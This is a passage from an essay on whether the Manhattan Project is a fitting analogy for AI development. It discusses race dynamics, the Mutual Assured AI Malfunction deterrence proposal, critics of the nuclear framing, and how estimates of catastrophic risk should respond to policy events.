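A crash programme may also provoke the competition it was meant to win. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that racing to superintelligence without knowing how to control it would force China, which had not been trying very hard, to respond in kind. The original Manhattan Project outlasted the threat that had motivated many of its scientists. They joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Common Dreams points out that this threat had largely subsided by the time the project was well under way. Work continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

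Slogans are much weaker evidence of a race than contracts or construction. If a government planning an all-out race would invoke the Manhattan Project 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to fund science would do so 60% of the time, Wright's phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It should raise the estimated chance of a race from 50% to 60%, and p(doom) from 10% to 11%.

It is also hard to know how much of the racing comes from the analogy. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, identifies an important source of the idea as a 2021 report from a national security commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission warned about China's plans and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate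 AI much. Companies also compete for customers, and would do so without the analogy. If the chance of a race would have been 45% without the analogy and is 50% with it, the analogy accounts for half a percentage point of the 10%.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Schmidt later helped to write a proposal that uses nuclear history to argue against a crash programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would be impossible to hide, and rivals would treat it as a threat. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that each nuclear superpower could expect if it attacked the other. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning, which runs as follows:

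1. One state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else has it.
2. If the project succeeds and the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, every state is in danger.
3. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.
4. They can do so with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.
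5. The first state expects this, and so has little to gain from starting.

Timing makes MAIM harder to sustain than nuclear deterrence. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack if some of its weapons survive. Under MAIM, rivals have to act before a state's superintelligence project succeeds, because a state that controls a superintelligence may be able to defeat any attack. They therefore need to know how far the project has got.

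A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let *s* be the chance that rivals stop the project, *G* the gain to the state if it succeeds, and *C* the cost if it fails. Trying is worthwhile as long as *s* is below

G / (G + C)

If a state would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, rivals can deter it only if they would stop more than 90% of its attempts. If they had a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, a 90% chance of then being willing to act, and a 90% chance of sabotaging it successfully, they would stop only 73% of attempts, so the state would go ahead. A state that feared losing control of its own system would expect to gain less from success and be easier to deter.

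Mowshowitz doubts that states would meet these conditions. Each government would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that a rival believed it too, and that the rival would risk a serious conflict to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also suspects that sabotage would gain only a few months, and that AI systems will make sabotage harder as they take over more of the work and the error checking.

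Detecting a rival's progress may be the hardest part of the deterrence proposal. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects that no similar method will detect when someone first builds a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal requires more reliable monitoring of rivals than its creators admit.

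In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. The original proposal suggests building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects count as destabilising, and using AI to help with inspections.

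MAIM could lower p(doom) by making an unrestrained race less likely. If it cut the chance of a race in the earlier example from 50% to 30%, total p(doom) would fall from 10% to 8%. But MAIM could also start a war, because it relies on the threat of attacks on data centres. If those attacks added a 5% chance of a major nuclear war, and about 2% of such wars would kill everyone (the share implied by the superforecasters' medians), the chance of extinction would rise by 0.1 percentage points. MAIM would then be worth supporting if only extinction counted, but someone who also cares about a war that kills hundreds of millions might not welcome it.

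### Where the model fits badly

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the nuclear analogy has "won out" over comparisons with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and that it is misdirecting AI policy. One of her objections is that the two technologies cause harm differently. A president who orders a nuclear strike can kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company releases a product that causes harm later, when some of its users use it maliciously. She quotes two other experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing such a capability to the public. A policy aimed at getting a powerful model first may therefore neglect the danger that begins once the model is released.

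AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb. It argues that limits on AI therefore also hold back useful products, so governments will be less willing to impose them.

AI has no essential ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent is advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese company that depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and trained models are easy to copy. Export controls therefore delay the spread of AI rather than prevent it. They offer less protection than nuclear controls, but even a delay lowers the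 risk if developers use it for safety work.

The last difference is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. A country whose models are a few months behind still gets most of the benefit. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl similarly argues that American policy wrongly assumes a single finish line and a single winner, even though the United States and China are following different paths.

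This matters for p(doom) because the risk that leaders will accept depends on what they think they would lose by coming second. A government might accept a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it expected to be conquered otherwise, but not if it expected only to lose some export sales. If the nuclear analogy wrongly persuades leaders that second place means defeat, it raises the real risk. However, AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. People with a high p(doom) often expect this, so the argument about gradual benefits will not reassure them much.

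Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, objects that the comparison makes the present look too safe. The Manhattan Project brings to mind conscientious scientists working for a government in a war against fascism, but AI came out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising, and its leaders have enormous conflicts of interest. Tooze adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the threat to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

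If Tooze is right, the Manhattan comparison could make estimates of p(doom) too low. A company that stops today may lose its investors and customers to a competitor, but someone who imagines a disciplined government project may assume that a responsible person could halt it. On the other hand, private companies have to obey the law, and a government can regulate them more easily than it can restrain its own secret weapons programme.

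### Restraint as part of the nuclear record

Defenders of the comparison can answer that nuclear history includes much more than the rush to build a bomb. Hatz's review found that writers often use this history for examples of failures to avoid. In November 1945, some of the scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded what became the Federation of American Scientists because they believed they were responsible for how people used their work. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) looks to the nuclear age for lessons about AI.

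Some critics of the analogy accept part of this defence. Gibbons finds the analogy helpful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and the same worry applies to a chief executive who alone decides when to release a model. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model for developing AI but that its surviving institutions could help with the challenges AI brings. The Modern War Institute calls Cold War deterrence theory the richest body of strategic thought on how rivals can avoid escalation, but says readers should use it selectively.

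Alarm could also lead to restraint in the AI industry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced systems, with more outside observers. This sequence does not prove that the alarm, let alone a nuclear comparison, caused the proposal. But if such proposals succeeded and cut the chance of a race from 50% to 20%, p(doom) in the earlier example would fall from 10% to 7%.

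Warnings can also fail to bring controls. Tooze reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a managed pace, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries' race could drive humanity "off a cliff". An official who hears this warning could decide to negotiate, or could decide to speed up development for fear that the other country will never keep an agreement.

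### When an estimate should follow events

A crash programme to build AGI makes a disaster more likely if it leads developers to neglect safety, even if the officials who funded it misunderstood the Manhattan Project. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin the bank by making its customers withdraw their money. A customer who hears about the queue outside can reasonably raise their estimate of a collapse, even if they know the rumour was false.

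In the example of the crash programme, the increase from 10% to 13% is therefore not a distortion, because it is based on what governments and companies are doing with AI. That evidence would be just as strong if they had raced for some other reason. The officials may have made an error in their reasoning that the forecaster did not. Lowering an estimate in response to an effective treaty is not a distortion either, even if nuclear history inspired the treaty.

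A forecaster can still change an estimate by the wrong amount. Someone who had already assumed that Congress would fund the programme should not raise their estimate again when it does. Someone who predicts a race only because the United States and the Soviet Union had one is relying on the analogy and has no evidence of conduct to justify a higher estimate.

Estimates also differ in what they assume about policy. The audience at Harvard estimated the chance of disaster if companies proceed largely unimpeded. A new law restraining companies would be a reason to lower an estimate that takes all possible policies into account, but not the Harvard estimates. If someone says 20% on the assumption that nobody acts, and governments then reduce the risk to 12%, the first figure was not necessarily too high, and it may even have helped persuade governments to act.
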